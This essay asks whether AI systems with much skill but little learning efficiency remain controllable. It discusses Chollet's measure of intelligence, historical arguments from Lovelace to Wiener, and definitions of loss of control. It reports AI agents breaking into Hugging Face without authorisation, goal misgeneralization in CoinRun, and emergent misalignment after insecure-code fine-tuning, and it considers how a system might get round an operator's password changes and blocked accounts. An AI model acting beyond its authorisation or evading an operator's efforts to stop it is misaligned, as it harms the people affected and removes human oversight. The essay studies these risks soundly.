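# Do skilled but unintelligent AI systems remain controllable tools?

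## What does it mean to call an AI system skilled but not intelligent?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers distinguish a system's skill from its intelligence. Skill is how well the system performs a given task, however it came to do so. They use "intelligence" only for skill-acquisition efficiency, or learning efficiency for short, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a system can have a great deal of skill and almost no intelligence. These researchers therefore don't call current AI systems intelligent, though many people do because the systems can write software, draft contracts and pass professional examinations.

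The distinction between skill and intelligence matters because people conclude from it that a system with much skill but little learning efficiency remains a tool, which acts only as its operator directs. This is the controllability claim. The operator is the person or organisation that sets a system to work and can change or stop it. The everyday meanings of "intelligence" and "control" are too vague for testing the claim, so both terms need definitions first.

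### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The definition of intelligence comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then at Google. He started from a survey in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had condensed some 70 definitions into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet saw two ideas in theirs: skill, which is achieving goals, and learning, which an agent needs to achieve them in a wide range of environments, some of them unknown in advance.

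Psychologists draw a similar distinction, from Raymond Cattell's 1971 theory, between crystallized skill and fluid intelligence. Crystallized skill is stored ability that can be reapplied to familiar kinds of problem, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems unlike those met before. People who have one usually have the other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines. A programmer can write the chess knowledge in, or let the machine practise on as many games as the budget allows. Either way, the developers "buy" skill, as he puts it, and the skill no longer shows how good the machine is at learning.

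An old objection to separating skill from intelligence is that whenever a computer masters a task, critics say the task never required thought, a habit the writer Pamela McCorduck named the "AI effect". Chollet replies that this objection confuses a process with its product, because the intelligence on display in a chess program is that of the researchers who wrote it. His reply adequately defends the distinction, but it doesn't show that the word "intelligence" should apply only to the process. Chollet himself offered his definition as a useful one among many valid ones. Someone who prefers Legg and Hutter's definition can call the same chess program somewhat intelligent without disputing any facts about it. Any conclusion about control must therefore rest on the system's low learning efficiency, not on whether it is called intelligent.

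### The formula

In plain words, Chollet's measure is the rate at which a learner converts what it already knows and what it goes through into new skill, at tasks that are worth doing and that hold some surprise. Lightly simplified, the formula reads:

I = average over T of [ ω × θ × sum over C of ( p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks |
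| T | One task from that range, such as chess |
| ω | The value that the person measuring places on being good enough at the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as good enough |
| C | A curriculum: one sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training that brings the system to that level |
| p(C) | The probability that the system goes through that curriculum |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: how far the task departs from what training prepared the system for |
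| P | Priors: what the system contains about the task before training |
| E | Experience: what training then offers it |

Chollet measures generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the fraction of that program that the system already contains before training. Experience is the total relevant information that is new to the system at each training step. Repeating a lesson therefore adds nothing to a system's experience once it has absorbed the lesson, but keeps adding to it until then. In Chollet's example, a fast learner masters a task in ten steps and a slow learner needs ninety more of the same lessons, so ten steps count as experience for the fast learner and all hundred count for the slow one.

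Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the solution that would still be missing if one already had the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is high when the shortest program that fits the training data does poorly on new situations. Chollet gives a toy example with two labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if greater than zero", but this rule fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the two original points and gives each new point the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly.

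An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Two systems learn to sort a company's post by department, and both end up sorting 95% of letters correctly. The fast learner needed 10 sample letters and the slow learner 100,000. Suppose that GD is 0.5 and P is 0.2 for both, that each letter carries new and relevant information worth 0.03 of the solution, and that the slow learner absorbs so little from each letter that the next is just as new to it. The value and skill terms are equal for both systems, so they drop out of the comparison. The table also includes a program with complete, hand-written sorting rules.

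| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Hand-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sorted correctly | 95 in 100 | 95 in 100 | 95 in 100 |
| Training examples | 10 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 3,000 | 0 |
| GD ÷ (P + E) | 1 | about 0.00017 | 0 |

The slow learner used ten thousand times as many examples as the fast learner, and its score is about six thousand times lower. The gap in scores is smaller than the gap in examples because both systems start with the same priors, which make up a good part of the fast learner's total. The hand-written program scores zero because it contained the whole solution from the start. All three systems sort the current letters equally well. But when the company opens a new department, the fast learner may need a handful of letters to adapt, the slow learner may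 need many thousands, and a programmer has to update the hand-written program.

The arithmetic is simple because the inputs are made up. No general procedure finds the shortest program that solves a task, so nobody can compute a real system's score exactly, and Chollet sought only a computable approximation. Someone must also choose the range of tasks and the value of each, and Chollet ties these choices to what matters to people. So anyone who calls a current system unintelligent in this sense is relying on comparisons and tests.

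Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which became the first of the ARC-AGI benchmarks ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or moving the red object until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then receives a new grid and must construct its partner, including its height and width. It has three tries, and an almost correct grid counts as wrong. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only what one school of developmental psychology takes to be innate, such as the expectation that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and some elementary geometry. Every task is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the 600 evaluation tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them. A typical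 person solves most of the evaluation set without practice. The design keeps prior knowledge and experience roughly equal across test-takers, so that differences in score mainly reflect the ability to work out a new rule. This control is imperfect because the score is the percentage of tasks solved, and developers who manage to train a system on enough similar puzzles could raise it without making the system a more efficient learner.

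### A program or a programmer?

Chollet's formal set-up separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it generates. The system takes in situations and feedback from a task and generates a skill program, which maps any new situation to a response. During training, the system generates a new skill program at every step, receives feedback on the response and updates itself. Evaluation then uses one frozen skill program, without the intelligent system. Chollet therefore attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that generated it. In his example of a neural network that plays a game, the procedure that builds and trains the network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program.

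Chollet notes that a skill program with a working memory can deal with a series of connected situations autonomously, with no further contact with the system that generated it. This matters for control because autonomy, which means sensing, deciding and acting without a human approving each step, does not require intelligence in his sense. Even a household thermostat has a little autonomy.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit this scheme neatly. Training sets a model's weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use, so by analogy with the game-playing network, the trained model is a skill program. Yet if a user types three worked examples of a made-up task into the prompt, the model will often complete a fourth. The examples change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, which engineers call in-context learning.

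Chollet argued on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* in June 2024 that a language model handles a slightly new problem by fetching a program it has already memorised, or a blend of several, and applying it to the input. He rejected the word "learning" for this process, but granted that it resembles learning because the model fetches a set of rules rather than a finished answer.

This builds on a comparison Chollet made earlier in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), where he likens a large language model (LLM) to a database that holds millions of small programs as well as facts, and a prompt to a search query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key that locates a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. Unlike an ordinary database, this one is continuous. A request to "lyrically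 rephrase" the poem lands at a neighbouring point and retrieves a program that behaves a little differently, and there are usable points between the entries that nobody put there.

Chollet told Carroll that a programmer looks at an unfamiliar problem, models it mentally and writes exact instructions for solving it. He called the result a "crystallized static program" and said all the intelligence belongs to the programmer. He also said that a chess engine has no intelligence, even though it can defeat nearly everyone.

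Chollet's essay presents this comparison as one mental model among several, and the distinction it draws is not sharp. A database that returns blends of its own entries already does some of what a programmer does, and nobody has identified the point at which blending becomes writing. Fixed weights don't settle whether a system is intelligent either. Chollet also gives a program-synthesis engine as an example of an intelligent system. This is software that examines an ARC puzzle and outputs a program to solve it. The engine's own code can stay the same from one puzzle to the next, and he counts it as intelligent because of what it generates. A language model can be treated the same way, with the examples in the prompt as its training phase, the model with its fixed weights as the intelligent system, and the model as conditioned by that prompt as the skill program.

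Both descriptions are legitimate because they define the system differently. If the system includes the original training, it is a very inefficient learner, because it needed vast quantities of text. If it includes only the trained model and the prompt, everything absorbed in training counts as priors. Those priors cover nearly the whole solution to a familiar task, so the score is close to zero. On an unfamiliar task, the score depends on how well the model copes, which only testing can reveal.

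Chollet said the language models of mid-2024 had "non-zero intelligence", but far less than his three-year-old son, who designed his own Lego cars after seeing about five and handling fewer than a thousand bricks. "Skilled but not intelligent" is thus shorthand for much skill and little learning efficiency, and a model's successor may not fit the description even if the model does.

### What control consists of

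An operator controls a system to the extent that she can direct, predict, correct and stop it. Directing it means getting it to work on what she wants done, and predicting it means knowing beforehand what it will do. Correcting it means changing its behaviour so that an error does not recur, and stopping it means halting it soon enough to make a difference.

A cheap robot vacuum cleaner has some of these and lacks others. Its owner can direct it to the kitchen by putting it there and closing the door, and she can stop it by picking it up. She can predict that it will eventually cover most of the floor, but not what route it will take. If it swallows a sock, she can't teach it to avoid socks, so she tidies the floor instead. This causes little worry because the machine is slow and light. A person who lights a firework can aim it and roughly predict where it will go, but can't correct or stop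 it once the fuse has burned down. Both devices learn almost nothing, yet their owners only partly control them.

Chollet's formula does not refer to an operator, and he declined to model why an intelligent system should pursue the goal of writing good programs. A low score therefore does not settle whether a system meets any of the four parts of control. Inferring any of them from learning efficiency, as the controllability claim does, requires a further argument.

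The opposite condition is loss of control, which a UN panel defined in 2026. The General Assembly had established this panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 with 40 experts. Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), concerns agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention. Under the brief's definition, as worded in the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), control is lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously.

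The definition from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explicitly mentions directing and stopping a system. Constraining a system, or keeping it within limits, overlaps with correcting it but is different, as a fence can constrain a dog without training it. The definition doesn't mention prediction, so an operator who can't predict a system's next action but can always halt it has not lost control in the panel's sense. The word "reliably" sets a demanding standard, because someone who stops a system once may have been lucky. The panel applied that standard to an incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. It found that halting the agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones, and it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The definition covers any autonomous AI system, however efficiently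 it learns.

This broad term covers cases that differ greatly in seriousness. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts them into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. It places twelve scenarios from earlier literature by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both, so the boundaries between degrees are approximate. A narrower term, "loss-of-control incident", describes a single event in which a system acts outside its instructions or limits and its operator fails to prevent or promptly stop it. Such an incident may end within an hour, whereas the condition the panel defines can exist before anything has gone wrong.

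## Why would such a system stay under its operator's control?

The oldest argument for the controllability claim is that a machine does only what people tell it to do. This argument predates the electronic computer by a century. François Chollet has added two more. The first is that a system that cannot adapt does only what its developers planned. The second is that intelligence is an ability that comes without goals, so a system becomes dangerous only if someone adds goals and autonomy to it. Only the first of Chollet's arguments depends on how efficiently a system learns.

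### Lovelace, Turing and Samuel

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In her Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she cautioned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything, but "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

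Taken literally, those last words mean that the engine can carry out any procedure people can spell out. Later writers turned this ability into a limit by adding the word "only". It appears in Alan Turing's paraphrase and in a heading in The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, where Mark Halpern defends Lovelace's view and argues that computers are valuable precisely because they can't think. The addition is reasonable, since a machine that originates nothing would presumably do nothing except follow orders. But only the limit would reassure an operator, because a machine that is able to follow orders might also do other things.

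In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered several versions of Lovelace's remark. He granted that she had no evidence of machines that could learn, but pointed out that this did not show they couldn't. He also answered the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". Machines often surprised him, he said, largely because he had predicted their behaviour hastily and got it wrong.

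He argued that people who think machines can't surprise them wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have to run it to find out what it does.

Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. The example shows only how little an observer can learn from behaviour, since someone with the code could run it to get the answer. Still, a program this small, which did not need to learn anything, was enough to defeat prediction from its replies. Its operator kept the other parts of control and could change it or switch it off.

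Turing expected machines that learn to be harder to follow. Their teacher would often know very little about what happened inside them, though the teacher might still predict their behaviour to some extent. Given such machines, Turing found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

The saying has two meanings, and his reply refutes one of them. It can mean that a machine follows its instructions exactly, which is true unless a part fails. It can also mean that the machine does what the person who gave the instructions intended, which may be false even when every part works.

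The same ambiguity appears in a 1960 dispute. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines could exceed their designers' limitations. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes Wiener's example of a game-playing machine whose program lets it push the button in a nuclear war. By following the rules of its game, the machine would probably do anything to secure a nominal victory, even if humanity did not survive, and it might act too fast for people to know when to turn it off.

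Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

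Samuel may well be right, but his description also fits Wiener's war machine. The programmer put in the intention to win, and the subsidiary intention to sacrifice the population follows from it by rules that the programmer also put in. The machine can therefore cause a catastrophe that nobody ordered without having a will of its own.

Samuel returned to the dispute two decades later in draft comments on an earlier, calmer paper of Wiener's. Samuel (1981) recalled that in 1952 Wiener had thought the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. Wiener's reason was that machines were much less complex than brains. Samuel believed that this gap had narrowed greatly but that Wiener's early conclusion still held, and he complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. Samuel had therefore stopped relying on machines'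 limited abilities and relied instead on their lack of a will, while Chollet has appealed to both.

### The argument from planning

The appeal to limited ability comes from Chollet's undated essay *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*. The essay mentions the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, and driverless rides from the company Cruise, which suspended them in October 2023, so he probably wrote it between those dates.

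The essay divides AI into three kinds:

- **Cognitive automation.** Developers encode human skills and concepts in software, either by writing rules or by fitting a curve to a dense sample of examples. Chollet put nearly all current AI here.
- **Cognitive assistance.** People use the same technology to extend their own thinking, for example when a designer works with an image generator inside a drawing program.
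- **Cognitive autonomy.** Artificial minds exist for their own sake, set their own goals and adapt to situations that their creators did not foresee. They might even have emotions. He regarded this as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

Cognitive autonomy in this sense is much more demanding than the ordinary autonomy of a thermostat.

For Chollet, the ability to adapt to the unknown separates cognitive autonomy from automation. He compares current AI to a cartoon character. An animator can draw every frame by hand or capture an actor's movements, much as a developer can write rules or train a model, and either way the character "will perform the scenes you planned for". The plan can allow for some variation, as when the developers of a driverless car know that a pedestrian may step into the road but not when. On this view, automation can't handle a kind of event that nobody thought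 of.

Chollet concludes that people should not expect current AI to become autonomous, develop a will and take over the world. Further progress along the same path would not change this, just as better clocks do not lead to a time machine. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Current AI systems consist of human skills and concepts that developers have written in as rules or captured from examples.
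2. Such a system cannot adapt to situations that its developers did not prepare it for.
3. Therefore, it does only what its developers planned.
4. A system that does only what its developers planned does not adopt goals of its own or turn against people.
5. Therefore, it remains a tool.

Chollet's main evidence that such systems adapt poorly is the history of self-driving cars. By his estimate, companies had spent about $100 billion on them in ten years, roughly half the cost of the Apollo programme after inflation. The resulting cars could handle a controlled subset of driving situations and depended on millions of lines of human-written code. This is decent evidence about the systems of that time but weaker evidence about later ones. Language models have since improved on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark. Afifi-Sabet acknowledges this in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*,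 an article sympathetic to Chollet's doubts. But the argument has a gap even if current systems can't adapt at all.

A system that cannot adapt may still do something its developers didn't plan. Adapting means responding well to a situation, and a system that can't respond well to something new may still respond. A ticket barrier and a satellite navigation device are both inflexible. When the barrier can't read a ticket, it stays shut. When the navigation device has an old map, it directs the driver into what is now a pedestrian street. The barrier causes no trouble because its designers made it do nothing when it can't read its input, not because it can't learn.

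By Chollet's own account, language models resemble the navigation device. He told Carroll that a model that has memorised a solution to a type of problem will give the same solution even when a single changed word has made it wrong, and that the model can't tell that it is wrong. The argument therefore also needs to assume that the system stops or asks for help whenever it meets something outside the plan. Low learning efficiency doesn't imply this and, if anything, makes it less likely, because a system that can't cope with new situations may also be bad at detecting them.

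In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a June 2024 interview, Patel asked why a model needs to handle unfamiliar situations if its training can cover everything. Chollet answered that no training can, because the possible tasks are infinite and the world changes every day. If he is right, any system that stays in use for long will meet situations its developers did not plan for, and a system that can't adapt will get many of them wrong. Chollet offers this inability to adapt as a reason not to worry about AI, but it is also a reason to expect unplanned behaviour.

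Operators care about effects, and a planned behaviour can have unplanned effects in the wrong setting. A defender could say that the system is still doing what was planned, but that is a fair description only of the mechanism. Someone who installs a pump to empty a flooded cellar has not planned for it to empty the neighbour's pond, even if the pump works the same way in both places.

The word "planned" also fits a trained model less well than a cartoon. Developers choose the training data and method, but they do not go through the model's responses one by one as an animator goes through frames. Chollet admits that language models surprise people, but he told Carroll that someone who had seen all the training data would not be surprised. This is close to the assumption that Turing rejected. No one can read that much text, and anyone who did would still have to work out which blend of it a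 given prompt would produce. Chollet's point is about originality, and he may be right that the models he described lacked it, but an operator needs to foresee what a system will do whether or not it is original.

In the same interview, Chollet described a type of program that does invent things, the genetic algorithm. It starts with many candidate solutions, scores them by a rule the programmer chose, keeps the best, perhaps the top tenth, alters or recombines them, and repeats. If the range of possibilities is wide enough, he said, such a program can produce entirely new systems "that no human could anticipate". Chollet thought it needed far too many trials to be a practical way to search for artificial general intelligence, but that does not prevent it from producing results its author did not expect.

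### The argument from goals

When Carroll raised the possibility of AI taking over the world, Chollet dismissed it, saying that artificial general intelligence did not exist and that nothing available in 2024 would lead to it. He argued separately that the fear would be mistaken even if someone had found a promising way to build general intelligence.

He said that intelligence is an ability to find paths, which does not include a destination. To build a threatening machine, he argued, somebody would have to give it autonomous senses, the power to act, a value system, the ability to set its own goals without supervision, and superintelligence. People would need to "engineer the danger very deliberately". His example was Skynet, the fictional system in the *Terminator* films that its makers connect to a nuclear arsenal.

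Chollet regarded intelligence without these additions as a tool. He compared it to efficient energy, which people can use to generate clean power or make a bomb. He called it "pretty much harmless" but immediately added that it would be in the hands of humans, who are dangerous.

He was talking about machines much more intelligent than any that existed. If the argument works, it covers a system that learns superbly, provided that nobody gives it autonomy and goals. It offers no comfort about a system that learns badly and has both. Chollet himself said that the combination of autonomous sensing, acting, values and goals is already dangerous "even before you add intelligence". His position in the interview comes to this:

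| | Without autonomy and its own goals | With autonomy and its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning efficiency | A tool | Already dangerous |
| High learning efficiency | Still a tool, though people can misuse it | More dangerous |

Learning efficiency affects how dangerous an autonomous system is, but it doesn't determine whether a system is a tool. The argument from goals therefore doesn't support the idea that a system stays controllable because it learns inefficiently.

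Adaptability, goal-setting and independent existence can occur separately, but Chollet's essay obscures this by grouping them together as cognitive autonomy. Low learning efficiency would be good evidence of control if the three always occurred together, because a system that couldn't adapt would then also lack goals of its own. Chollet gave a counterexample when he told Patel that many insects have no intelligence. Their behaviour evolved and is built into their nervous systems, so they can survive without learning anything. A wasp, for example, adapts to very little, but it isn't a tool under human control.

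A machine can be dangerous without the value system that Chollet thought someone would have to add on purpose. Wiener's war machine has no goals of its own. Its programmers chose the goal, which was to win, and the harm came from the way the machine reached it. Chollet's comparison with pathfinding allows for the same problem. A person chooses the destination, but the pathfinder computes the route, which may go through somewhere the person would never have agreed to.

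He also told Carroll that no machine is autonomous, if only because machines depend on people for power and can't maintain themselves forever. By that standard, an employee who relies on a supermarket for food isn't autonomous either. In the same answer, he gave a less demanding definition of autonomy, the ability to perceive the world and act in it without human mediation. AI agents come much closer to meeting that definition.

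Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who wants much stricter limits on AI, agrees with Chollet that the danger lies in autonomous action. He called it the central threat in a September 2026 AFP interview, which appears in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Chollet said in 2024 that no machine had this autonomy, but Bengio was discussing programs that had already acted on their own. OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

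### What a defender can still say

Learning efficiency matters for control because an operator who tries to stop a system gives it new problems to solve. Suppose a system has done something its operator didn't want, so she changes the passwords, disconnects a server and blocks the account it was using. A system that can't solve new problems will soon get stuck, just as a chess engine that can beat a world champion can't stop someone from unplugging it. The system may do damage, but it can't keep doing damage against someone who adapts faster.

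This version of the claim is that the operator can stop the system, even if she fails to predict it. It therefore does not rely on the faulty inference from "cannot adapt" to "does only what its developers planned". Its strength depends on how new the operator's moves are to the system. Patel suggested to Chollet that a task unfamiliar to people might be familiar to a model that had seen so much in training. People have written a great deal about getting round passwords and blocked accounts, so a system with vast stored skill may already have ways round both. The system's poor learning helps the operator only if she finds, in time, a move that its stored skill does not cover.

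Another defence is that Chollet meant AI remains a tool as long as people do not hand decisions over to it. He advised Carroll's listeners not to delegate any decision-making to a language model. They might use it to correct the typos in an email, he said, but they should not let it write their emails. On this reading, an agent that escapes its operator's control is not a counterexample, because somebody let it make decisions against his advice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat control as something that people and institutions have to maintain.

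If this defence is right, the remaining danger comes from the people who use these systems. Franzen (2026) similarly writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an opinion piece published after the Hugging Face break-in, that he worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Bengio also warned of misuse in February 2026, when he predicted systems that would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands", according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless': Godfather Of AI* (2026). His prediction implies that a stupid system can still be dangerous, but it is consistent with the controllability claim, because a system in the wrong hands may be doing exactly what its operator wants.

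As a condition, however, the claim is hard to dispute, mainly because it amounts to little more than the observation that a system does not act on its own if nobody allows it to. The advice not to allow this is sensible, and it applies equally to systems that learn quickly and slowly.

The essay and the interview with Carroll leave open how Chollet's view applies to the agents of 2026. Afifi-Sabet quoted him in October 2026 alongside recent warnings from technology executives, but the quotation came from the 2024 interview with Patel and was about OpenAI's effect on progress towards artificial general intelligence. A defender of his view has two ways to describe an agent that breaks into another company's computers without authorisation. If the agent is autonomous, Chollet's warning about autonomy applies to it, however inefficiently it learns. If it is only replaying programs it stored in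 training, it still counts as automation, which means automation can do things its operator never planned.

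## Can an operator predict and correct a system that learns inefficiently?

A trained model with fixed weights always responds to the same input in the same way, apart from any randomness its developers add. But an operator can foresee what a program will do only if they know what is in it, and whether they know depends on how the program was made.

A programmer who writes software to sort a company's post has to decide what should happen to each kind of letter, and the code records those decisions. If the code sends invoices to the wrong department, a colleague can find the line responsible and usually work out what the programmer meant.

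A neural network contains no such record. It consists of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. The network may pick up any regularity that fits, whether or not its developers intended it, and they can learn very little about which one it picked up by looking at millions of weights. This is opacity, the operator's inability to tell from a system's internals what it will do and why.

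Opacity and low learning efficiency are separate properties. The company could use 100,000 old letters to compile a table showing which words usually belong to which department. This method needs many examples, but anyone can read the table. A deep network trained on the same letters may need just as many examples and produce nothing a person can read. The controllability claim is about learning efficiency, but an operator who wants to predict a system has more reason to worry about opacity.

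### The agent that ran past the coin

An early experiment showed how a trained system can pursue something its developers never chose. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

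Software generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent learned very slowly. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later repeat of the experiment that used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong target. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

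The developers had specified the reward correctly. But in the training levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same points, so nothing in training favoured the behaviour they wanted. "Goal" here describes only a pattern of behaviour. Under the formal definition, an agent has a goal if its path looks more like an attempt to maximise some reward than like the output of a procedure with no target. An agent can meet this definition without having a will, so the result is compatible with Arthur Samuel's view that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. The developers had put this coincidence into the training levels, although they did not mean to teach it.

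Part of the agent's internals was readable but led to the wrong prediction. The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Anyone relying on these estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

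A second game shows how hard it can be to guess what a system has learned. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never separated colour from shape, so the developers could not tell from the agent's good results which one it was following.

A defender can reply that such faults are easy to fix once someone finds them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's choice of target. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find the coin anywhere after training that varied its position only within the last fifth of the level. The fix took more variation in another maze, where a mouse had to find cheese that at first always lay in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until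 the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In both cases, the developer has to notice which two things the training data failed to separate. That is easy in a game with one coin but much harder when the training data is a large part of the internet.

### Equal in testing, different in use

Training the same network on the same data twice can produce two models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace many failures of deployed models to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test examples like those they trained on. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

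The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged about 76% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the altered ones. A larger classifier that had first trained on far more images coped better, but its copies still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on photographs with reduced contrast.

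Differences of this kind matter in a clinic. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities of disease for each of the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital that compared the two on the standard test would have had little reason to prefer either.

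In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Some versions relied much more than others on a gender stereotype that no developer had asked for.

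These results are direct evidence against inferring that a system that cannot adapt does only what its developers planned. The developers' plan was the same for every copy, so it can't explain why the copies behaved differently. The models are old and much smaller than today's, and the experiments don't show how large the differences are in current ones. But the copies differed because several solutions fit the same examples, and that cause does not depend on a model's size.

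### Correcting one answer at a time

An operator may still be able to correct an error they could not foresee, but Chollet thinks this is difficult with language models because they learn so inefficiently. In the June 2024 interview, Carroll brought up the bad answers Google's AI assistant had been giving in search results and the hope that people could fix them one by one. Chollet replied that developers have no other option.

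Chollet said that a company training a language model typically employs several thousand people full-time to work on queries that the model handles badly. They write better answers, correct existing ones or choose the best of several, and the company trains the model on the results. Each fix applies to only one query, and Chollet called it "virtually impossible" to fix a general category of issues at once. He described a language model as a curve through a very large number of data points. Developers can add points, and the model will fill in between them, but they can't insert a rule that holds for a whole class of problems. If the system were intelligent, he said, they could explain why its answer was wrong and it would apply the fix to the entire category.

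Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a similar complaint in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. He says experts can supply answers to common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite and covering more of them becomes ridiculously expensive. A long tail of prompts always remains outside the training set, and on these a system that seemed very clever suddenly produces nonsense.

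If Chollet and LeCun are right, low learning efficiency reduces control. A mail-sorting system that needs thousands of letters to adapt to a new department will keep misdirecting post until it has them. Such a system will be equally slow to learn from its operator's corrections, a drawback that people who find slow learning reassuring have to accept.

An operator can sometimes get around this by writing a correction into a language model's prompt, which the model will often apply to a whole class of cases without any training. But the correction works only while it remains in the prompt, and only as reliably as the model follows it. A system that doesn't learn at all can also be easy to correct. A programmer can fix a whole category of errors in a hand-written program by changing one line, because she can read and edit the code. Correction is hardest when a system learns poorly and is also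 opaque, as large neural networks often are.

### When a small change spreads

Experiments have shown that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, sometimes changes the model's behavior far beyond those examples. Chollet's account implies that the effects of a correction would stay close to the examples used to make it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

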